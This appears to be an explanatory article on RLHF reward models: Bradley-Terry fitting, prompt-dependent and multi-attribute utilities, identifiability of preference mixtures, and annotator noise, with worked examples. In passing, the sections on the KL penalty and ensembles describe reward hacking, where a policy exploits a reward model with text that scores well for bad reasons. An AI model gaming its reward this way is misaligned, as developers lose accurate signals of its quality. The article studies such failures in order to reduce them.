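# Reward models for preferences that change with the prompt: context-aware rewards and multi-dimensional utilities

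## What a reward model learns, and where the prompt comes in

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on judgments by people or another AI system about which of two answers to a request is better. They then train the language model to give answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

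Which response is better depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for a one-word reply doesn't want three paragraphs, however good, and a factual error matters more in an answer about drug doses than in a limerick. Work on context-aware rewards and multi-dimensional utilities tries to make the reward score reflect this dependence. An ordinary reward model already takes the prompt as input, so in principle it could learn the dependence without the newer designs.

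### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the loop in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, each with a prompt x, two responses and a verdict on which response is better, and fit the reward model to these verdicts. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

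*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models using labels from about 40 contractors. The reward model's dataset had 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 pairwise comparisons. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is respectable for such open-ended work, but any model of their judgments has to allow for a good deal of noise.

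In the last step the policy does not chase reward alone. Training maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only accurate near the kind of response that labelers compared. A policy that wanders far from those responses can find text that scores well for bad reasons, which researchers call reward hacking.

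RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between supervised fine-tuning, which teaches format and basic instruction-following, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF covers what no program can check, including tone, style, and the many small judgments about what a reader wanted.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn verdicts into scores, most reward models rely on a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ is

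P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the verdicts in the dataset come out as probable as possible, or equivalently so that the average of this loss is as small as possible:

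loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

For the prompt "In one word, what is the capital of Australia?", a half-trained reward model might give 2.0 to "Canberra" and 0.8 to an accurate paragraph about the city. The gap is 1.2, so the predicted probability that a labeler picks the single word is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77. If the labeler picks it, the loss is −log 0.77, about 0.26, and training widens the gap a little. If the labeler picks the paragraph, the loss is about 1.46, and training narrows the gap with a gradient more than three times as large.

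*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about the randomness in annotators' choices that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a fixed utility given its prompt. Each annotator perceives that utility with a personal error and picks whichever response then looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the formula results. The same distribution applies to every prompt, so annotators are assumed to be exactly as noisy about poems as about tax law. Comparing rewards across prompts depends on this assumption.

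### The prompt is already an input

In the standard implementation that Lambert describes, developers take a language model, feed it the prompt followed by the response, and attach a small linear layer that converts the internal state at the last token into one number. The score therefore depends on both texts together. Suppose the prompt in the example changes to "Tell me about the capital of Australia" and the two responses stay the same. The same network can now give −0.5 to "Canberra" and 1.1 to the paragraph, which predicts that only 17% of labelers would pick the single word. One scalar function r(x, y) can therefore represent a preference reversal, in which the better of two fixed responses changes with the prompt.

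A scalar reward model can rank qualities differently for every prompt if it is a sufficiently flexible function r(x, y) of the prompt x and the response y. A function r(y) that ignored the prompt would force the same ranking on all of them.

In the appendix of *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a stronger result, which gives the exact conditions under which a prompt-dependent reward captures everything a developer cares about. They start from a preference over whole language models instead of single responses. They define a language model as a rule that assigns to each of finitely many prompts a probability distribution over finitely many responses. Two models can be mixed by following the first with probability λ and the second otherwise, on every prompt. The theorem puts four axioms on the developer's preference.

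- Completeness: of any two models, the developer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then mixing both with the same third model, in the same proportion, leaves A's mixture ahead.

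The preference satisfies all four if and only if, for some function r(x, y), the developer ranks models by the sum of π(y|x) × r(x, y) over all prompts and responses. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x.

The proof uses an older theory of choice under uncertainty, in which a decision-maker does not know which state of the world will occur and chooses between "acts", plans that fix a lottery over outcomes for each state. The two settings are mathematically the same if we treat prompts as states, responses as outcomes and language models as acts. Whitfill and Slocum can therefore apply a proposition from David Kreps's *Notes on the Theory of Choice* (1988), which gives the additive form for utilities that may differ from state to state. A one-word answer is worth more to someone who asked for one word, just as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Textbook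 treatments usually also assume that tastes stay the same in every state. For language models, that would mean that preferences over responses never vary with the prompt. Whitfill and Slocum reject this as implausible and leave the assumption out.

The sum in this result contains no separate probability for each prompt, so r(x, y) has to reflect both how often a prompt comes up and how much a good response matters there. Independence is also a stronger assumption than it seems. Suppose a developer wants the model to give the same answer to two paraphrases of a question and doesn't mind which answer. The developer is happy with a model that always answers A or one that always answers B, but likes a half-and-half mixture less because it will sometimes answer the paraphrases differently. That preference violates independence, and no r(x, y) summed prompt by prompt can express it.

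### What comparisons leave open

The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but not that comparisons can recover it. Labelers nearly always compare two responses to the same prompt. If we add to every score a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so the predicted probabilities and the loss don't change. These comparisons therefore can't determine c(x), however many we collect.

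*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) illustrates this with an example in which the "prompt" is an engine's mileage, low or high, and the "response" is to keep the engine or replace it. Rawat computes the policy that is optimal for a known reward under a KL penalty, then works backwards from that policy to a reward.

| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Recovered reward |
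|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered rewards preserve the gap between keeping and replacing the engine, which is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But they are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage. As a result, keeping the engine at low mileage scores slightly below keeping it at high mileage, although it originally scored well above. Similarly, if a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another prompt scores 2, that is no evidence that the first response is better.

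This is harmless for training the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r(x, y)/β). Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies this product by the same factor for every response to the prompt, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

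The levels cause problems when someone uses them. For example, a common defence against reward hacking is to train several reward models and take the lowest or the median score. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that these statistics mean nothing if each model has a different c(x), and adds a small term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Sun and colleagues question comparing responses only within a prompt, and study comparisons across prompts. Those would put the levels for different prompts on a common scale, though it isn't obvious what a labeler means by calling a sonnet better than a bug fix.

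How much a gain on one prompt is worth against a gain on another depends on the scale of the rewards, not on c(x), which cancels out because a gain is a difference between rewards on the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that the reward in their theorem is unique up to a constant for each prompt and one positive multiplier common to all prompts. Tripling the rewards on a single prompt would change which model the developer prefers, but it would not change any labels if the data record only which response won.

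The main impossibility result follows from this. Suppose two developers agree about which response is better on every prompt, but one cares mostly about medical questions and the other about style. If they have to choose between a model that does better on a medical prompt and one that does better on a stylistic prompt, they will choose differently. But their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those data must give both developers the same model, which will be the wrong choice for one of them.

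Bradley-Terry training still produces an exchange rate between improvements on different prompts. It infers the size of an improvement from how often people choose the better response, which is valid only if noise is equal on all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum give a persuasive counterexample. Nearly everyone will choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and nearly everyone will choose correct health information over dangerous misinformation, so the two improvements get about the same reward gap. In real datasets, most pairs have a single label, so these frequencies can't be observed.

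These trade-offs do occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimization, Rafailov and colleagues' method for fitting the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the examples it ended higher than it began. As a remedy, they asked labelers how much they would pay to get the better response, and trained on those amounts. In a small test with 401 cases, where labelers could also say which of two whole models they preferred, training on amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for ordinary comparisons. In full-scale training, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly barely changed (51.6% against 51.1%), while the share weighted by willingness to pay rose from 52.8% to 56.7%, as one would expect if the amounts carry information about which prompts matter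 but little about which response is better. The payments were hypothetical and the main dataset came from five labelers, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Three problems that remain

A reward model r(x, y) can rank responses differently for every prompt, but that may not be enough. The prompt may leave out the context that decides which response is better, there may be too little data to learn each prompt's ranking, or the preferences may be ones that no single score can represent.

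Missing context is the most familiar of these. A parent or a medical student might ask "How do vaccines work?", and x is the same string in both cases. Suppose 70% of those who ask want the plain explanation and 30% want the technical one. The best Bradley-Terry fit then gives the plain explanation a reward log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the technical one, and more data only makes that estimate more precise. Optimizing a policy against this reward widens the imbalance. If the starting model gives both explanations equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the plain one more than 99.9% of the time, so medical students almost never get the technical one. Differences in taste between people can produce the same split in the data, but here the same person would want either explanation, depending on the purpose.

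Labelers are poorly placed to supply information missing from a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that they did not write the prompts and may misread what the user intended. At one point OpenAI had them mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Reward models that take a written context alongside the prompt address this problem, because the context can state the fact that decides which response is better and the score can depend on it.

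Sparse data are a problem even when the prompt contains everything relevant. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from different language models. The Arena data they cite cover 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. That is far too few to estimate N separate scores, which takes on the order of N log N comparisons. The reward model can therefore only work by generalizing from features that responses share.

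Their convergence theorem indicates how much data that can take. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of dimensions in the numerical representation of prompt and response, and s reflects how smooth the true preferences are. With s = 2, halving the bound takes four times the data when d = 2 and 2⁵⁰ times the data when d = 98. This is a worst-case bound, and real preferences are surely more regular than that, or reward models would not work at all. But an unstructured network may learn the wrong regularities. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if most winning responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, the fitted model may give detail and politeness more weight on every prompt, including those where they are irrelevant. The paragraph about Canberra could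 then outscore the single-word answer. To reduce the amount of data needed, models with prompt-weighted attributes score a few named qualities, such as correctness and brevity, and learn from the prompt only how much each should count.

Finally, some preferences can't be represented by any scalar score, however much context and data one has. If labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A on the same prompt, then r would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Suppose each of these preferences holds in 70% of comparisons. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The preferences also violate the transitivity axiom, so there is no longer a guarantee that any reward exists. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) makes this objection to scalar rewards, citing experimental work on intransitive choice that goes back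 to Amos Tversky in 1969. Preference embeddings avoid the problem by giving each response a vector and computing preferences pair by pair.

However, preference data can contain a cycle even when nobody's preferences are cyclic. For example, people might use one prompt for three equally common purposes, ranking the responses A, B, C for the first, B, C, A for the second and C, A, B for the third. Each ranking is transitive, but in the pooled labels A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. An embedding would fit that pattern well, while a reward model with the purpose written into its input would have no cycle to fit.

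## Finding how preferences depend on the prompt, and choosing a form of utility

Two preference labels can conflict because someone answered carelessly, because two people have different tastes, or because two prompts call for different things. Letting the utility depend on the prompt helps only with conflicts between prompts. These causes look the same in a dataset with one label per pair, so a developer considering a more elaborate reward model should first collect some extra labels.

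### Noise and taste

The easiest check is to show the same person the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which participants compared two responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which drew on stored memories about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, so the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

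The repeat rate, which is how often a labeler gives the same answer when shown the same pair twice, limits how accurately any reward model can predict the labels. Leaving ties aside, suppose a labeler picks the response they usually favour with probability p each time. Two answers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. A perfect reward model would match only 80% of such labels, and fewer if p varied from pair to pair while the repeat rate stayed at 0.68. If a model already reaches 77% on data like these, extra structure can improve its accuracy only a little, however much preferences depend on the prompt.

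The Bradley-Terry model predicts some of this noise, because it treats a choice between two options with similar rewards as close to a coin flip. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found this pattern when participants chose repeatedly between the same two patients. In the controversial scenarios, answers were more stable when a fitted model gave the two patients scores that were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43.

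Agreement between different people is not obviously lower than agreement between one person's answers on two days. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports 63% to 77% agreement between annotators for three early RLHF projects, including InstructGPT. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two larger datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, with four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair). Agreement on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, with more than slight preferences involved, on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

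If two people agreed with each other as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answer, there would be no personal taste left to model. We can't tell from the published figures whether this is true, because they come from different tasks. In the memory study, everyone judged their own queries, so nobody else labeled the same pairs. A developer needs to measure both agreement rates on the same pairs. Around 330 independent repeats are enough to estimate a rate near 68% to within five points, which is few compared with the tens of thousands of labels in a typical dataset.

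Zhang and colleagues also read a sample of disputed pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. They attributed 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases at least partly to verbosity, and about a fifth in each dataset to underspecified prompts. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes rather than mistakes. That may be right, but they inferred the causes from the text and did not question or retest the annotators. An annotator who picks the short answer to "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" may like brevity in general, or may have imagined a shopper in a hurry. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by stating the purpose in the prompt and collecting new labels. Any disagreement that disappears came from missing context, and any that persists among self-consistent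 annotators is probably due to taste.

A fitted reward model cannot replace these tests. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on the two datasets, the models predicted about as strong a preference on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. This happened even when they trained on every individual label instead of the majority label.

Some labels may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Developers could drop such annotators or give them less weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives them less weight systematically. It estimates the true label and each annotator's reliability together, by maximum likelihood, and trains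 mostly on feedback from reliable sources.

Both remedies can remove useful information as well as noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. And if the prompt leaves out the user's purpose, an annotator who tends to imagine the rarer purpose will look unreliable, even though every answer may be right for that purpose. Consistency checks also can't detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "easy to act on".

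### Testing for an effect of the prompt

With noise and taste measured, the next step is to sort prompts into classes, such as mathematics, medical advice and creative writing, and see whether the same qualities win in each. Let sₖ(x, y) be the score of response y on attribute k, from a human or AI rater. One can then fit

log-odds that a person prefers y₁ = Σₖ [wₖ + aₖ(class) + bₖ(person)] × [sₖ(x, y₁) − sₖ(x, y₂)]

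Here wₖ is the average weight of attribute k, aₖ adjusts that weight for the class of prompt, and bₖ adjusts it for the person labeling. If dropping all the aₖ terms barely worsens the fit, the weights can be the same for every class of prompt. The bₖ terms help keep differences between people from being mistaken for effects of the prompt. For this to work, each person has to label prompts from several classes. If only nurses label the medical prompts and only programmers label the code, a difference in taste between the two groups will look like an effect of the prompt.

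Studies of related choices have used simpler versions of this test. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), evaluators chose between remarks by people and by language models, and picked the model's remark in 66% of trials. Adding the speaker's communicative goal significantly improved the fit of a regression that already accounted for differences between evaluators and between items (p = 0.006). *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) asked people which kind of explanation they wanted from an automated system, and found that their answers depended on both the scenario and the individual. So finding one kind of difference does not rule out the other.

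Differences in the size of the weights between prompt classes can be misleading, because a logistic regression can't separate the size of the weights from the amount of noise. Suppose the fitted weights for accuracy and brevity are 2 and 1 on technical prompts, and 1 and 0.5 on casual ones. People may care half as much about both qualities in casual conversation, or they may care just as much and answer twice as noisily. In either case the ratio of the weights is the same, so a scalar reward with fixed weights orders the responses correctly on both kinds of prompt. Evidence for prompt-dependent weights has to come from ratios that change, or better still from a weight that changes sign.

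*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) measured how strongly various attributes predict that a response gets the highest score in a conversation. For reasoning and nuance, the coefficient was 1.036 (interval 0.888 to 1.185) over all conversations and 0.766 (0.549 to 0.992) in unguided ones, where users could talk about anything. The gap could arise because users care less about nuance in casual chat, or because scoring is noisier there. The intervals overlap, and the full sample includes the unguided conversations, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the weights differ.

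Reversal pairs avoid the problem of scale by keeping two responses fixed, changing the prompt or adding a context, and asking again which response is better. The Reasonable Preference Reversal data does this with a written context that decides the verdict. Some verdicts will flip by chance. If labelers repeat their own choices 68% of the time, 32% of verdicts will flip when nothing relevant has changed. Wording can also matter. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave a harm score of 100 to one request for instructions to sabotage a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that asked for essentially the same thing. A sensible baseline is therefore the flip rate under a paraphrase that keeps the meaning the same, with only the excess over that rate counted as an effect of context.

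The order of the responses needs randomizing for the same reason. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), survey respondents choosing between two regulatory proposals picked the first one 55.8% of the time. If a repeat test always shows the responses in their original order, this bias toward the first option inflates the repeat rate.

Counting cycles also requires a baseline, because noisy labels produce some cycles even when a scalar reward fits the preferences. For example, if labelers prefer response A to B with probability 0.8, and B to C with probability 0.8, then under the Bradley-Terry model they prefer A to C with probability 0.94. One label for each of the three pairs will then form a cycle about 7.5% of the time, compared with 25% if labelers guess at random. A few cycles are therefore no reason to abandon scalar rewards. A cycle is worth modeling separately if the same people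 reproduce it when they see the pairs again with the purpose of the request stated. Stating the purpose rules out cycles that come from pooling labels given with different purposes in mind.

### Why an algorithm can't find the contexts by itself

A mixture model assumes that k hidden reward functions exist and that each label comes from one of them, drawn at random. Casper and colleagues state that binary preferences cannot identify such a mixture without additional context, and they list this among the fundamental problems of RLHF. If so, fitting a mixture model to ordinary preference data would not reveal the hidden purposes, and would not replace the work of sorting prompts and writing contexts.

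The earlier question about how vaccines work shows this for a single pair of responses. There, 70% of labels favour the plain explanation over the technical one. Perhaps 70% of askers always want the plain one and 30% always want the technical one. Or perhaps everyone has the same mild preference for the plain one, with a reward gap of 0.85, and the labels favouring the technical one are due to noise. Both accounts predict 70%, so more labels of the same kind will not show which is right.

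The theorem that Casper and colleagues cite is more general. It concerns the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings by drawing the top response with probability proportional to e^reward, removing it, and drawing the next from those that remain. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that a mixture of k such models is not identifiable from complete rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer alternatives. Identifying two reward functions therefore requires rankings of at least four responses, and identifying three requires at least six. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, extended the result to incomplete rankings. If the data consist only of pairs, a mixture of two or more models is not identifiable, however many alternatives there are.

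*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two populations ranking four responses. In the first, half the people rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. Both populations split evenly on A against B and on C against D, and everyone puts A and B above C and D. Comparing only two or three responses at a time can't distinguish the populations. They differ in whether the people who like A best also prefer C to D, and only rankings of all four responses show this. In the paper's synthetic test with known clusters, a mixture trained on pairs did no better than random guessing at recovering three or four clusters.

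However, a family of mixtures counts as "not identifiable" even if only a few of its members can't be told apart from another mixture. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that mixtures of two Bradley-Terry models over at least five items are identifiable except for a set of measure zero. The sentence in Casper and colleagues is therefore too strong as a general statement about binary preferences, but it is still close to the truth for language models. The 2022 result assumes that we know the exact win probability for every pair among the five items. For one prompt, that means collecting many labels for each of ten pairs of responses, whereas a normal dataset has one pair and one label.

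Extra structure in the data can help. Li and colleagues lengthen each ranking by generating more responses with an untrained base model and placing them at the bottom. This improved the recovery of clusters in their experiments, but nobody labels the added responses, so the gain depends on the assumption that they are worse than the existing ones. In a check with models trained on the separate criteria, 81% of the added responses did score below the existing ones. Two or more labels known to come from the same person with the same purpose are more dependable. In the vaccine example, such labels would always agree if the split reflected two fixed purposes, but only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time if it were noise around one shared preference. Recording the purpose is best, because it then doesn't have to be inferred.

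### One example, several forms

Once a developer knows how preferences depend on the prompt, they can choose among a handful of forms of utility. A small example shows how these differ. Suppose we rate responses from 0 to 1 on safety and detail. On a maths prompt, response A scores 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for detail, while response B scores 0.9 and 0.5. Two responses to a prompt about medication have the same scores as A and B. Labelers prefer the more detailed response on the maths prompt and the safer one on the medication prompt.

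Fixed weights can't reproduce this. Preferring A on the maths prompt requires

0.5 w(safety) + 0.9 w(detail) > 0.9 w(safety) + 0.5 w(detail)

which simplifies to w(detail) > w(safety). Preferring B on the medication prompt requires w(safety) > w(detail). With equal numbers of both prompts, the best fixed weights are equal, and the model predicts 50% everywhere.

The weights can instead depend on the prompt, with 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for detail on maths, and the reverse on medication. On the maths prompt, A gets 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, and B gets 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. On the medication prompt, A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.82. The preferred response leads by 0.24 on both prompts. Multiplying this margin by 10 and applying the logistic function gives a preference probability of about 0.92. Without the multiplier, the probability could never exceed about 0.73, because weights that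 sum to one, applied to scores between 0 and 1, can't produce a margin above 1.

An unrestricted score r(x, y) can fit the example just as well, but the weighted sum needs less data if detail means the same thing on every prompt and only its importance changes. The weighted sum is also easy to refute. With positive weights, a response that scores lower on some attributes and no higher on the rest can never get the higher reward. If labelers prefer that response, the list of attributes is incomplete. For example, a one-word answer to someone who asked for one word would lose on detail and gain nothing on safety, so the list should include brevity.

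*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) provides some evidence that a short list of categories can cover most preferences. Human raters saw pairs of responses with the winner marked and had to say why it had won. They could choose from 21 categories of preference, and chose "other reasons" only 8.35% of the time. Even fewer categories may be enough within a single topic. However, the raters were explaining other people's choices, so they may have given plausible reasons that weren't the real ones.

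The forms compare as follows, where s is an attribute score and c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.

| Form | What determines the preference | Can the better profile change with the prompt? | Can preferences on one prompt form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flexible score | r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) | Yes | No |
| Attributes with fixed weights | Difference in Σ wₖ sₖ(x, y) | No | No |
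| Attributes with prompt-dependent weights | Difference in Σ wₖ(x) sₖ(x, y) | Yes | No |
| Correctness gate with fixed weights | Difference in c(x, y) × [1 + Σ wₖ sₖ(x, y)] | No | No |
| Pairwise score | g(x, y₁, y₂), which changes sign when the responses swap places | Yes | Yes |

The third column is about profiles of attribute scores. Even with fixed weights, the better of two texts can change with the prompt, because an answer that is correct for one question may be wrong for another. Prompt-dependent weights are necessary only when one profile beats another on one prompt and loses to it on a different prompt.

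As for the last column, prompt-dependent weights add structure to a scalar reward but don't let it express cyclic preferences. Whatever the weights, a weighted sum gives each response to a prompt a single number, and ranking by a single number can't produce a cycle.

People who compare responses by a rule of thumb instead of adding up scores can have intransitive preferences. Suppose three responses have accuracy and brevity scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.8, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.8), and a reader picks the more accurate of two responses unless their accuracy differs by less than 0.15, in which case the reader picks the briefer one. This reader prefers the second response to the first and the third to the second, but prefers the first to the third because their accuracy differs by 0.2. A model can reproduce this cycle only if it scores pairs of responses rather than each response separately, as the General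 Preference Model does using vectors.

### When attributes don't add up

Every weighted sum assumes that attributes contribute separately. Multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis concerned with options that have several valued dimensions, calls the condition additive independence. It holds if preferences over lotteries depend only on the chances of each level of each attribute, and not on which levels occur together. In the simplest test, one lottery gives even chances of a response that is high on both attributes and one that is low on both. The other gives even chances of high-low and low-high. Each attribute is high half the time in both lotteries, so someone whose preferences satisfy the condition is indifferent between them. In terms of rewards,

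r(high, high) + r(low, low) = r(high, low) + r(low, high)

Rearranged, the equation means that improving one attribute is worth the same whatever the level of the other. This condition is different from the independence axiom in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. That axiom concerns mixtures of language models and is compatible with any r(x, y), additive or not.

Prompt-dependent weights need additive independence only within each prompt. Detail may be worth less on a medication prompt than on a maths prompt without violating it. The condition fails if, on the same medication prompt, detail is worth less when the response is unsafe. That seems likely, because precise instructions for taking a dangerous dose are worse than vague ones. Changing the weights from prompt to prompt can't fix this, because the value of detail depends on whether the response is safe. Additive independence also fails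 when two qualities serve the same purpose. For instance, a worked example and an analogy may each make an explanation clear, so that having both adds little.

The standard check is to add products of attribute scores to the regression and see whether they improve the fit. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* adds all two-way products and a three-way product for its regulatory proposals, since respondents might value safety more when a government is in charge. With many attributes, there are too many products to test easily. Twelve attributes have 66 two-way products, so it makes sense to test only the few combinations where there is reason to expect an interaction.

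Correctness is the most common such case. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, point out that a fixed weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that enough of a lesser quality makes up for the lack of an essential one. Suppose a maths solution earns 1 if its answer is correct, plus up to 1 each for good reasoning and conciseness. A wrong solution with 0.8 for reasoning and 0.9 for conciseness scores 1.7, while a correct one with 0.4 and 0.2 scores only 1.6. A correctness gate sets the other rewards to zero when the answer is wrong, so the scores become 0 and 1.6. Jang and colleagues used a gated reward to train a model for conciseness. They name SCOPE-RL and SpatialThinker as earlier systems with gates.

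A large enough weight on correctness would also rank every correct solution above every wrong one. In this example any weight above 2 is enough, because the other two rewards add up to at most 2. But the weighted sum still gives a short wrong answer more reward than a long wrong one, whereas the gate gives both zero, so only the gate violates additive independence. Which is better depends on whether conciseness has any value in a wrong answer. A drawback of the gate is that when a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, all attempts score zero and the policy learns nothing from comparing them.

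A gate in the reward also doesn't guarantee that training will respect the priority. Jang and colleagues propose instead correcting each response with a specialist model for the most important requirement it fails. With four specialists, this method kept about 90% of the specialists' gains in accuracy and correct reasoning. They compared it with other methods, including a policy trained on a correctness-gated reward, and the best of these kept about 57%.

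Gates are one of several non-additive rules worth comparing with a weighted sum. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) describes others as models of how people choose between two candidates to represent them. One uses only the most important attribute. Another goes through an ordered list of attributes and stops at the first on which exactly one candidate matches the respondent. Both have very few parameters, so if either predicts held-out labels as well as a weighted sum does, the weights probably add little predictive accuracy.

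### What the fitted weights mean

Prompt-dependent weights are attractive partly because a developer can interpret them. But whether a weight of 0.8 on safety for medication prompts reflects what people want for those prompts depends on where the attribute scores came from.

If the model learns weights and scores together from comparisons, only their product affects its predictions. Halving every safety score on a prompt and doubling the weight of safety changes no predicted probability, so the weight by itself carries no information. Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't fix this when the model can also redefine the attributes. In the example above, the model could replace safety and detail with two blends, P (10% safety and 90% detail) and Q (90% safety and 10% detail). Weights of 0.875 on P and 0.125 on Q for maths, and the reverse for medication, give every response the same reward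 as before, including 0.82 for response A on the maths prompt. A developer who labeled P "detail" and Q "safety" would conclude that the weights on detail and safety are more lopsided than they are. Comparisons alone don't determine the separate products either, only differences in their sum between responses.

Rating the attributes directly removes the ambiguity, because the scores are fixed before fitting starts and can't change to compensate for different weights. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a fixed procedure to score each pair on features (12 in one run) such as the relevance of the memories, unwarranted personal assumptions and the number of headings. A logistic regression then learns a single weight for each feature from the 291 pairs on which participants had a clear preference. On participants whose labels it had not seen, the model predicted 72.8% of choices, compared with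 59.6% for a language model that judged the pairs directly. Applying the formula above to the 73.9% repeat rate for clear preferences gives a ceiling of about 85%. This leaves room for improvement, but 291 pairs are too few to learn how 12 weights vary with the prompt.

Even with ratings, if two attributes rise and fall together in the data, for example because longer responses are also more detailed, many ways of dividing the weight between them fit almost equally well. It helps to include pairs in which only one of them changes. The weights also depend on how the rater defines each attribute. If the rater mistakes caution for safety, the estimated weight of safety will really be the weight of caution, even if the estimate is precise.

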